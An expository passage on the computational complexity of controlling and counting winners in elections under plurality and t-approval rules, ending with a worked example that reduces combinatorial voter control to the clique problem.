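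The chair may also be unable to control exactly who turns up, and may instead want to know how likely p is to win. If every set of at most k pool voters is equally likely, finding this probability requires counting the sets that make p win. *Probabilistic Inference of Winners in Elections by Independent Random Voters* (2021) cites a result by Wojtas and Faliszewski that this counting problem is easy for plurality but #P-complete for t-approval with t at least 2. For those t-approval rules, counting the winning sets is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, even though finding one winning set is easy under 2-approval and 3-approval. *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* (2014) gives polynomial-time counting methods for plurality and t-approval when preferences are single-peaked.

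Recruiting one voter may also bring in others, such as friends or people who saw the same television advertisement. *Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (Bulteau, Chen and colleagues, 2014) shows that even plurality is then NP-hard to control. The problem is also W[1]-hard in the number of recruits, so a running time whose exponent grows with this number again seems unavoidable. The proof needs groups of only three voters.

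Suppose w has 6 votes, p and g have 3 each, and the chair may recruit three people. Each recruit votes for p but brings two friends who vote for g. The chair needs all three recruits for p to tie with w, and g can then gain at most 3 votes without overtaking p, so the recruits must have only three different friends between them. If we draw each friend as a point and each recruit as a line joining their two friends, the chair has to find a triangle. With larger numbers, the chair has to find a large group of points that are all joined to one another, which is the NP-complete clique problem.
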